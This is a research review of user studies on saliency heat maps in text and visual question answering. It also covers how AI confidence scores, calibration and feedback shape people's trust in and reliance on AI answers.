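No rating is objectively correct for a given shade of red, so the researchers could not count errors. They tested instead whether anything besides the score helped to predict the ratings. Their statistical model, a generalised additive mixed model, places perceived importance on a continuous scale:

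perceived importance = f₁(score) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant + sentence

Each f is a smooth curve fitted to the data, so an effect can rise, level off or fall. The last two terms account for people who give high ratings throughout and for sentences that receive high ratings. The model also estimates six cut-off points that divide the scale into the seven ratings. These were about two units apart, so an increase of two units raised the rating by about one point.

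### Properties that changed the ratings

The score had by far the largest effect, so participants broadly understood the colours, but other properties also affected their ratings. Schuff and colleagues checked the results in two further studies. In one, 25 German speakers rated how important words were to a supposed fact-checking AI, again with random scores. In the other, 60 people rated words in English reviews, with scores that integrated gradients produced for a real classifier. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect.

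| Property | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place of the sentence in the series of 150 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's score in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| How positive or negative the word is | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
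| Position of the word in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

Word length was the only factor that affected perceived importance in all three studies. In the first, perceived importance rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. In German, which has longer words, it levelled off at about 15 characters. Schuff and colleagues suspect that longer words seem more important because they have a larger coloured area.

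Participants rated words as less important in longer sentences, perhaps because they could compare more shades. Their ratings also rose as they worked through the series. In English, the ratings were still rising at the end, so people who use such a display every day may read it differently from people who see it once.

Some of these effects were substantial. In the German study, the cut-off points between ratings were about 1.7 units apart. Full capitals added 1.91 units, or roughly one rating point, though the standard error was 0.96. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, about a quarter of a point. Numerals scored 1.39 units higher than punctuation marks when everything else, including colour, was equal.

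Participants' own ideas about the task also affected their ratings. They gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, which they would probably have relied on themselves. One person gave a red full stop a 3, explaining that it was unclear why a full stop would be important. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as participants replacing the hard question of how much a word influenced the model with the easier one of how much it would influence them.

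That participant may have read the colour correctly but not believed it. The question was about the model rather than the shade, and some disbelief was justified because the scores were random. The effect of word length is better evidence of misreading, although long words also tend to carry more meaning, which could make them seem more important whatever their colour.

### Correcting the colours or replacing them with bars

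Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to adjust the colours in advance, using the statistical model from the first study to predict how readers would misjudge them. For each word, they calculated

bias = u(s′, x) − u(s, x_ref)

Here u is the perceived importance that the model predicts, s is the original score and s′ is the adjusted score, which starts out equal to s. x is the word's length and other properties, and x_ref is a neutral set of properties chosen for comparison. If the bias is positive, the word will seem too important, so the method lightens it slightly. If the bias is negative, the method darkens it. Changing one word's shade changes the ranks of the others, so the method goes through the sentence repeatedly in ever smaller steps. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", for example, it lightened "thanks" and darkened the rest.

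The other remedy was to show each score as a bar in a separate area. Every bar had the same width and a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so a long word took up no more of the chart than a short one.

The 60 participants in the integrated-gradients study each rated 50 sentences with the original colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars. The table gives the p-value for each property's effect. A value below .05 indicates a significant distortion.

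| Property | Original colours | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | <.0001 | .021 | .378 |
| Length of the sentence | .231 | <.0001 | .897 |
| Place in the series | .258 | .644 | .025 |
| Rank of the score in its sentence | .0002 | <.0001 | <.0001 |
| How positive or negative the word is | .063 | .002 | .051 |
| How common the word is | <.0001 | <.0001 | <.0001 |

Bars removed the effect of word length, and the fitted curve was almost flat. This supports the idea that the coloured area caused the effect, because if people had overrated long words for their meaning, they should have done so with bars too. But people still judged scores relative to the rest of the sentence, which Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed scale to prevent.

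The colour correction did less well. The curve for place in the series was flat, which the researchers count as a success, but that effect was not significant with the original colours either, so there was little to correct. Word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different way, and sentence length now distorted them too. The correction may have worked poorly with real scores because the researchers had fitted it to ratings of random ones.

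Corrected colours also raised ratings overall by 1.11 units, about 0.7 of a rating point, while bars lowered them by 0.60 units, about 0.4 of a point. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, suggests that people underestimate values shown as bars and recommends filling the empty part of each bar with a second colour. This recommendation is based on research with ordinary bar charts, not on a test with word scores.

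People may also dislike bars. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to classify 200 research articles each with help from the language model XLNet, whose attention weights appeared as background colours, text brightness or bars under the words. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the marked words 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness with background colours and 1.75 with bars. They also reported more frustration with bars. By contrast, they rated the model's predicted probability above 4 on average with all three displays. A study of five people is weak evidence about users in general, and people may still read a less popular display more accurately.

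### The effect of neighbouring words

Readers take in several words at once, so the colours beside a word may also affect how important it seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 150 sentences from Wikipedia, a supposed fact-checking AI and the same rating question as before. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw scores from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, for the language model BART.

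The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how a neighbouring word's score affected the rating, separately for left and right neighbours and for neighbours that did or did not form a phrase with the rated word. Two words counted as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, as in "ice hockey".

| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
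| Left, same phrase | Pulls the rating towards its own score (p = .038) | No significant effect (p = .49) |
| Right, same phrase | No significant effect (p = .58) | Pulls or pushes, depending on the rated word's score (p = .01) |
| Left, no phrase | Pushes the rating away (p = .002) | No significant effect (p = .37) |
| Right, no phrase | Pushes the rating away (p = .049) | No significant effect (p = .06) |

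In the experiment with random scores, the colours of neighbouring words affected how important a word seemed only when that word had a medium score, between about 0.25 and 0.75. For example, if "York" were medium red in "New York since", a darker "New", which belongs to the same phrase, would tend to make "York" seem more important. A darker "since" would make it seem less important by contrast.

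With SHAP scores, only the right-hand neighbour in a phrase had a significant effect. It pulled the ratings of low-scoring words towards its own score and pushed the ratings of medium-scoring words away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related, whereas random scores are not. The SHAP experiment also had fewer participants. The experiments show that neighbours can change how people read a word's colour, but they do not yet provide a reliable way to predict when.

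Word length has now had a significant effect in all five experiments that used uncorrected colours, including these two. The paper reports that capital letters also had an effect in both, but its statistics show a significant effect only with random scores (p = .04, compared with .71 with SHAP).

Jacovi and colleagues question whether designers should keep colouring single words. Scoring whole phrases would spare readers from combining "New" and "York" themselves. Boyle and colleagues' tool for regrouping words scores whole phrases, but its evaluation did not measure how people read the colours.

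### From perceived importance to trust

These rating experiments measured neither trust nor reliance. The texts were reviews and factual sentences, and participants had no answer to accept or reject. The claim that misread colours affect trust in a question-answering system is therefore an inference. It depends on two plausible assumptions: that readers use the colours to judge whether the system relied on sensible words, and that this judgement affects whether they believe the answer.

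If the inference is right, different misreadings should have different consequences. Suppose a map of the Genghis Khan passage gives "title" and "declared" the same shade. Readers might think "declared" mattered more to the model because it has eight letters, about the length at which words seemed most important in the first study. This could make the wrong answer, "founder of the Yuan dynasty", look better supported. In another passage, the longer word might be irrelevant and make readers suspicious of a right answer. Since word length does not indicate whether an answer is right, this kind of misreading would probably make readers worse at detecting errors without making them more or less trusting overall.

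Readers tend to overrate the words they would have relied on themselves, which would probably make a saliency map seem closer to their expectations than it is. If people also have explanation confirmation bias, they would then accept more answers, including wrong ones.

The size of any such effect is hard to guess. Someone reading a 150-word SQuAD passage with 15 words marked may not judge how important each word was. When a display marks every chosen word in the same colour, readers have no shades to compare, although longer words still get larger marks.

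Schuff describes an experiment that comes closer to testing the link, though it too used reviews. The classifier looked up a positive or negative score for each word in a dictionary and added up the scores, so the displayed scores were faithful by design. It made systematic mistakes, for instance with negation. The 200 participants, in eight groups of 25, first saw 20 sentences with the system's decisions, half of which were wrong. Some groups saw the word scores as a heat map, some as bars, and others not at all. All participants then predicted the system's decisions on new sentences and filled in questionnaires.

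People trusted the system less with heat maps than with bars (p = .005) or no scores (p = .004). Yet they felt better able to predict the system with heat maps than with bars (p = .01), although the display made no significant difference to how well they actually predicted it (p = .24). Half the answers were wrong in both this study and the one by Pafla and colleagues, and in both, people who trusted the system more did worse at the task.

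Displaying the same scores in a different format may therefore affect trust. However, the analysis adjusted trust for how predictable people found the system, which itself depended on the display, so we cannot tell whether heat maps lower trust overall. Schuff also did not ask these participants how important individual words seemed, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether misread colours caused the difference.

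## Heat maps in visual question answering

Explanations have helped people more in some experiments with pictures than in those with text. In visual question answering, a system gives a short answer to a question about a picture. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 people to predict whether such a system would answer correctly. People who saw explanations predicted more accurately, mainly on questions that the system got wrong. However, two other experiments with the same task and studies of age guessing and image recognition found that heat maps made no difference.

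### The system and its explanations

The system used a 2017 design. One network turned the picture into a 14 × 14 grid, with 2,048 numbers describing each cell, and another turned the question into a list of 512 numbers. The system used both to calculate an attention weight for each cell. It then used the weighted picture and the question to choose one of 3,000 possible answers. A heat map of the weights shows which parts of the picture the system weighted most heavily when choosing its answer.

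There were 15 people in each of six groups:

| Group | Explanation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 4,124 |
| Spatial attention | Heat map of the attention weights | 1,826 |
| Active attention | The same heat map, which participants could redraw to see how the answer changed | 1,021 |
| Semantic | Boxes around the five objects with the highest weights, a diagram of how objects were related, and a written description | 1,261 |
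| Object attention | Heat map that followed the outlines of objects | 1,435 |
| All | All of these | 846 |

Some of this information came from outside the system. People had drawn the boxes and written the descriptions for an existing image dataset, and the attention weights only determined which ones appeared. The object maps relied on a second image network that the system did not use to answer questions. A gain in those groups is therefore weak evidence that the system's own attention weights are informative.

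### How the experiment worked

Participants first saw a picture and a question. If the trial included an explanation, they rated how helpful it was. They then predicted whether the system would answer correctly and said how confident they were. After that, they saw the correct answer, the system's top five answers with their probabilities, and an overall confidence score based on how widely probability was spread across the possible answers.

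The explanation groups alternated between blocks of five questions with explanations and blocks of five without, while the control group never saw explanations. The researchers left out yes-no and counting questions. Each person answered as many questions as possible in an hour.

The control group completed about 275 questions per person, compared with 56 to 122 in the other groups. If everyone used the full hour, control participants spent about 13 seconds on each question, while those who saw every explanation spent about a minute. Participants spent some of the extra time rating explanations, but they also had longer to study the picture. The control group, however, had far more practice and feedback, which should have helped it.

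### Accuracy and perceived helpfulness

The explanation groups predicted more accurately overall than the control group (p = .0001). The difference was significant when the system was wrong (p < .0001) but not when it was right (p = .061). The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart. Its chi-squared test treats the 10,513 predictions as independent, but 90 people made them, so the p-values are probably too small.

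The group that saw all the explanations predicted no more accurately than the other groups, and some participants said in interviews that they had felt overwhelmed or confused by conflicting explanations. People who could redraw the attention map were more confident than the other explanation groups, but they predicted less accurately than people who saw the ordinary map.

People predicted more accurately with explanations they rated as helpful if the system was right, but less accurately if it was wrong. (A chart caption swaps the two cases, but the paper's conclusion confirms this reading.) This would happen if people called an explanation helpful when it made them expect a correct answer. The pattern resembles the dilemma that Pafla and colleagues described for text.

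This is compatible with the overall gain. Explanations could help people anticipate errors on average because some look wrong, even though the convincing ones still mislead people.

### User confidence and the system's confidence

Alipour and colleagues also report that when people predicted correctly, their confidence in the prediction had a "substantial correlation" with the probability the system gave its top answer, but they give no coefficient. People who saw explanations were consistently more confident than the control group.

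Participants saw the system's confidence only after each prediction, so the correlation can't be explained by their copying the score. They must have used something else related to it, such as the picture, the explanation or their memory of earlier questions. The researchers conclude that participants had developed a mental model of the system, meaning a sense of when it would succeed or fail.

The correlation could also arise without people understanding the system. A large, well-lit zebra is easy for both people and machines to recognise, so both will tend to be confident about it. Moreover, when people correctly predict that the system will fail, those who understand it should be most confident when the system's own confidence is low. Better evidence of understanding would be a positive correlation for predictions of success and a negative one for predictions of failure, both growing stronger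 with practice.

No participant saw the confidence score before predicting, so the experiment could not test the joint effect of explanations and confidence scores. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), a smaller follow-up, came closer to doing so. All its participants saw the system's top five answers, their probabilities and a confidence score, and half also saw attention maps. After every four questions, participants ranked how well the system handled questions about actions, attributes, objects and counting. The table gives the correlation between their final rankings and the system's true strengths.

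| System | Answers and confidence | With attention maps added | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 design | .757 | .805 | .07 |
| Newer design based on BERT | .611 | .921 | < .0001 |

With the newer system, the maps seem to have added something beyond the confidence score. But each group had only ten people, and part of the large gain comes from the low score of the group without maps. The experiment measured what people learned about the system in general, which is different from judging a particular answer.

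### When the map looks right but the answer is wrong

Several of the same researchers later found no benefit from ordinary attention maps. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to predict whether a newer system would answer correctly. The workers' accuracy was 57.2 per cent without maps and 56.9 per cent with them.

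People tended to predict that the system would answer correctly when the heat map marked the part of the picture that mattered. The researchers measured how well the maps did this by comparing them with records of where other people had looked to answer the same questions. The average correlation was .32 when the system was right and .31 when it was wrong, so a sensible-looking map was almost no indication that the answer was right. In one example, the system was asked what kind of truck a picture showed. The map marked the truck, but the system answered "pickup" when it was a dump truck.

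Ray and colleagues tried to fix this with an error map. They trained another network that predicted with about 70 per cent accuracy whether the system would fail. The error map marked the parts of the picture that pushed this network towards predicting failure. If both the error map and the attention map marked the truck, the user had reason to expect a wrong answer.

They paired the error map with two new kinds of attention map. One came from the part of the system whose maps best distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The other came from a network trained to imitate where people look.

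| Display | Accuracy when the system was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 64.0% | 49.3% | 57.2% |
| Ordinary attention map | 63.2% | 49.6% | 56.9% |
| Most informative attention map and error map | 59.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| Human-like attention map and error map | 65.2% | 55.1% | 60.1% |

With the first pair, people caught more failures but also doubted more right answers. With the second, they caught more failures and doubted fewer right answers. Without maps, people predicted success 13 percentage points more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Both pairs widened this gap to about 20 points.

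An error map partly conveys confidence, since it comes from a network that estimates the chance of failure. The researchers point out that someone could exploit this by centring the map when the network predicts success and scattering it at random when it predicts failure. This artificial map scored far higher than any real one on their automatic measure of helpfulness. No group saw the predicted chance of failure as a plain number, so it is unclear whether marking a location added anything beyond that estimate.

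In an earlier study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested 280 crowd workers, each of whom saw one question paired with 100 different pictures. Neither attention heat maps nor Grad-CAM, which builds heat maps from gradients, significantly improved the workers' predictions of the system's behaviour. Bars showing the system's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden, did not help either. But these scores gave little information about whether the system would succeed, since a simple cut-off on them predicted success with only 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for always predicting success.

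Feedback worked much better. People who learned after each of the first 50 pictures whether the system had been right were 13 percentage points more accurate on the next 50 than people who got no feedback.

### Deliberately faulty maps

If people use heat maps to decide how far to trust a model, a map that marks the wrong things should put them off. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 people who guessed the ages of people in photographs. Most groups saw a model's guess first, and some of these also saw one of three heat maps:

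- a good map, which integrated gradients produced for the model that made the guess and which mostly marked the eyes, wrinkles and mouth;
- a misleading map from another model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with age;
- a random map, which marked an area near the edge of the photograph.

The model's guess was the same with every map, so only the quality of the explanation varied. Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the model's, which is closer to what other studies call reliance. In the table, a negative change means that the guesses of people who saw a map were closer to the model's than those of people who saw the model's guess without one.

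| Display | Average error in years | Change in distance from the model's guess, in years (95% interval) | How reasonable the maps seemed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0 | – | – |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | – | – |
| Guess and good map | 8.0 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 5.37 |
| Guess and misleading map | 8.5 | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) | 4.71 |

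Seeing the model's guess made people more accurate, but none of the maps significantly changed their accuracy or how closely they followed the model. Some participants noticed the faults. One described the marked areas as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another said the model had done poorly at recognising faces, but followed it anyway because its ages sounded mostly right.

The differences all went in the expected direction, and the intervals are wide enough to include sizeable effects. A random map could have moved people's guesses as much as 1.5 years further from the model's. The study therefore shows that obviously faulty maps did not cause trust to collapse, but they may have reduced it moderately.

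Another group saw the range of the model's top three ages and learned that a wider range meant more uncertainty. The group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as with good maps. No group saw both the range and a map.

### Saliency maps against answers alone

In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied a system that identified body parts, poses and actions in photographs. They randomly assigned 120 people to see the system's answers alone, see the answers with saliency maps, or use an explainer that answered their questions in a dialogue. Participants then predicted what the system would detect in new photographs.

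People who had seen saliency maps were no better at predicting the system than people who had seen only answers, while the dialogue group was significantly better than both (p < .01). The dialogue explainer estimated what each person already understood and revealed parts of a blurred picture accordingly, so it differed from a saliency map in several ways. The researchers call their measure "justified trust", but it does not measure people's attitude towards the system.

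The results for heat maps were less negative in the paper's second experiment. Groups of 12 non-experts studied 25 pictures with an image classifier's labels and then predicted its labels for eight new ones. They were right 21 per cent of the time with no explanations, 29 per cent with Grad-CAM, 38 per cent with SmoothGrad and 46 per cent with LIME. Akula and colleagues conclude that attention maps are ineffective, but the LIME result does not support extending that conclusion to heat maps in general.

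### Predicting success and accepting an answer

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In the study by Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, people made their predictions before they saw the answer, when an explanation was one of the few clues available. Once the answer appears, a person who can see a dump truck in the picture can reject "pickup" whatever the map shows. Explanations could therefore make people better at predicting whether the system will be right without making them better at deciding which answers to accept.

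Predicting when a system will succeed is still useful to someone who wants it to label thousands of photographs, because they have to decide in advance which questions it can handle and nobody will check every answer. But a user who reads one answer at a time has to decide whether to accept that answer, so better predictions are only indirect evidence about over-reliance.

The task cannot explain all the differences, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues and Ray and colleagues also asked people to predict success. Human annotations may have helped some of Alipour's participants, but the group that saw only attention maps also did better than the control group. Those participants spent longer on each question, which may have helped. The 2017 system's maps may also have been more visibly wrong when its answers were wrong. Researchers could check this by comparing its maps with where people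 looked, as Ray and colleagues did for the newer system.

For age guessing, the maps probably lacked the information people needed. A mark around the eyes shows which wrinkles affected the model's guess, but not whether they suggest an age of 45 or 55. Easy checking doesn't explain this result either, since nobody can tell a person's exact age from a photograph.

The method used to produce the map may matter too. Alipour's maps showed attention weights, Chu's good maps used integrated gradients, and results varied widely between methods in the classifier experiment. To separate the effects of method and task, researchers could show the same maps from one system to two groups. One group would predict whether the system will answer correctly, and the other would see the answer and decide whether to accept it.

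## Confidence alone: how stated confidence changes trust over repeated questions

A confidence score can help people decide which answers to accept, but only if answers with higher scores are more often right and people understand what the number means. People who have seen a system make confident mistakes may stop relying on its scores, even when its later scores are informative. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, with 297 people and a simulated question-answering system that showed its confidence but no explanation.

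### Betting on a simulated system

Participants saw a question, the system's answer and a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They then learned whether the answer was right, and won or lost the bet. Each person did this about 60 times.

The researchers used ChatGPT to invent questions that nobody could answer, such as which painting was discovered in a hidden vault in 2020, so participants could rely only on the confidence score. Earlier, when the researchers tried real trivia questions, some participants looked up the answers.

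| Kind of answer | Share right | Score when right | Score when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| Confidently wrong | 0% | – | 70–100% |
| Unconfidently right | 100% | 10–40% | – |

A control group saw only ordinary answers. Two other groups saw ten ordinary answers, then five that were all confident but wrong in one group and all unconfident but right in the other, and then 45 more ordinary ones.

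The ordinary answers, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call calibrated, do not fit the usual definition of calibration. Every answer with a score above 55 per cent was right and every answer below 45 per cent was wrong, so an answer with a score of 70 per cent was certain to be right. The expected calibration error works out at about 27 percentage points. The scores were still useful, since anyone who accepted only answers with a score of at least 45 per cent would have judged about 91 per cent of answers correctly. This rule failed on the five misleading answers but worked as well as before on the 45 questions that followed.

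The researchers measured trust by the size of the bet. But people could also bet that an answer was wrong, so bet size measures how confident users were, which here depended on how much they trusted the score.

### How far trust fell and whether it recovered

The control group bet about 7 cents on average and judged 89 per cent of answers correctly. The group that saw five confidently wrong answers bet about 5 cents and judged 78 per cent correctly. In an analysis that compared each person's bets before and after the errors, the estimated drop was 1.4 cents.

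The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Correct judgements | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements | Later earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
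| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

One confident error did not significantly reduce bets, but three did. By the end, people who had seen five errors made judgements almost as accurate as the control group's, but their bets had not recovered at all. They had relearned how to read the scores but were still reluctant to act on them, which cost them money.

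The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it shows that trust can stay low for dozens of questions, but not whether it stays low for days or weeks. The simulated system also never acknowledged its errors. In a study of social chatbots, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected its own factual error kept more credibility than one that someone else corrected, although some users' trust did not fully return.

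Correct answers given with low confidence reduced participants' bets less than wrong answers given with high confidence. However, participants in the two groups earned similar amounts per question afterwards (4.2 and 4.0 cents, compared with 5.2 in the control group), so underconfidence cost them nearly as much as overconfidence.

Distrust also spread between topics. In another experiment, the system answered both trivia and mathematics questions but was confidently wrong on only one of the two topics. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. If a chatbot is overconfident about arithmetic, users might therefore trust it somewhat less on history, even if its history answers are reliable.

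The researchers then tried to predict each bet. A model that used only the current confidence score was wrong by 2.9 cents on average, hardly better than the 3.2-cent error from always guessing the same amount. Adding the person's history to the same type of model reduced the error to 2.0 cents. The most useful part of that history was the person's average previous bet, so some of the improvement probably comes from some people habitually betting more than others.

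### Learning to correct for a misleading score

People can adjust to a miscalibrated confidence score if it is wrong in a consistent way and they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could judge the AI only from its confidence score. After each of the 50 trials, they learned whether the AI had been "correct".

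| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (low when right) | 42% | 69% |

The AI was right half the time in every group, so the gains did not come from accepting more answers. With the reversed scores, 44 per cent of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15 per cent in each of the other groups. Most people evidently start by assuming that higher confidence means a better answer, and some never stop.

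Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for v, the probability that a person thinks the AI is right, given its stated confidence c:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the score. Both change after each trial by an amount that depends on how far the outcome differed from what the person expected. In the group with the overconfident AI, people became more sceptical of the AI overall (b fell from 0.62 to −1.9) but more responsive to differences between its scores (w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8). They therefore went from taking a score of 60 per cent to mean about a 70 per cent chance of a right answer to taking it to mean about a 32 per cent chance.

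Baseline trust fell faster after the overconfident AI's errors than it rose after its correct answers. With the underconfident AI, trust rose faster than it fell, increasing quickly when an answer turned out to be right despite a low confidence score.

These people did better than those in the betting game because they faced one stable pattern. In the game, the pattern changed twice without warning, so someone who had just seen five confident errors could not know whether more would follow.

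### When nobody reveals the right answer

Outside experiments, people often don't find out whether an answer was right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs with an AI's help. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their answer.

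After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29 per cent of people with the underconfident AI noticed that its confidence scores were too low, and only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high. Most thought the scores were about right, and the three groups reported similar trust in the AI. Yet on the next 30 photographs, people adopted the AI's advice 40 per cent of the time when it was underconfident, 57 per cent when its average confidence matched its accuracy, and 70 per cent when it was overconfident. The advice raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the matched group, but by only 6.5 with the underconfident AI and 7.2 with the overconfident one.

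In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during the practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But they also trusted its answers less, although it was as accurate as before, and rejected more of its right answers than the matched group did. They gained about as much accuracy as people who had received no warning. Ten practice questions may have been too few to learn how to correct the scores, so people may have discounted the AI as a whole instead.

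Feedback matters even when there is no score. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, which they had instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 argued for either the right answer to four questions in a row or the wrong answer to all four. It then argued for a wrong answer to a question the person had already answered correctly with high confidence.

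| | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they became much harder to persuade if the chatbot had been wrong before, but without feedback the chatbot's record made no significant difference. Experience therefore corrects misplaced trust only when people can recognise errors. A miscalibrated confidence score is more dangerous when they cannot, because nothing prompts them to doubt it.

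### First impressions of a confidence score

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied how people first react to confidence scores and sources. In their experiment, 5,151 American users of generative AI each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with one of the following:

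- no indicator
- a small label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons showing sources
- source icons with confident or cautious wording.

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and gave their final ratings.

The indicators had small effects on first impressions. Average trust was highest with the confidence label and lowest with percentages, but the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. The type of indicator explained about 0.3 per cent of the variation in trust left after accounting for the other factors. These averages combine high and low confidence, so they are weak evidence of whether a score guided people's trust. A good score should raise trust in some answers and lower it in others, which could leave the average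 unchanged.

People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for low confidence, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Whether the answer was actually correct changed ratings by almost the same amount. The effect of stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so high confidence made wrong answers more believable too.

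Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. This is not surprising, because a score that estimates whether an answer is right adds little once people know the truth. Trust in the chatbot was 1.9 standard deviations higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Since participants saw only one answer, we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have relied on the chatbot's next score.

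Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones, averaged over right and wrong answers. They argue that confident errors are especially damaging. This agrees with the betting game, but the difference was only 0.11 standard deviations. High confidence scores had also raised expectations, so part of the larger fall may reflect a higher starting point.

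People trusted the medical answers least, regardless of the confidence indicator. The researchers suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for medical questions, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

### What people think the number means

The weak effects may be partly due to confusion about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a medical chatbot. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person believed high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

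A user who takes "85 per cent" to mean a 15 per cent chance of error has reason to check an important answer. Someone who thinks it means the chatbot has already done the checking has less reason to, and perfect calibration would not help them.

People may also want confidence scores more than they use them. In the researchers' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79 per cent said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, well behind searching online or reading the sources. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although they produced the least trust in the experiment. Lower trust is not necessarily a fault, since "30 per cent" may convey doubt more clearly than "low confidence".

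### Calibration, reported trust and decisions

Even people who know that a score is a probability may not treat it as one. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, they tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, adjusted a model's probabilities to allow for this. They used a standard formula for the weight w(p) that people give to a stated probability p:

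w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value estimated for Americans, a stated 90 per cent feels like 79 per cent and a stated 10 per cent feels like 17 per cent. The correction approximately inverts the formula, so the display shows roughly 90 per cent when the model's calibrated estimate is 79 per cent.

In one task, 150 people saw a neural network's forecast of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then revise their rating. Everyone worked through 20 cases, learned the outcome of each, and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

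Each person saw one of five kinds of probability: the network's original output, a calibrated version, either of these with the correction, or corrected probabilities paired with random outcomes. The researchers calibrated the output with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. They chose it over temperature scaling and two other methods.

Reported trust did not differ significantly between the four groups that saw real outcomes. The researchers also measured how closely each person's decisions followed the model's probabilities by correlating the two. Calibration alone raised the correlation slightly in the rain task and lowered it slightly in the loan task. Calibration with the correction produced a significantly higher correlation than every other condition, except the corrected but uncalibrated probabilities in the loan task.

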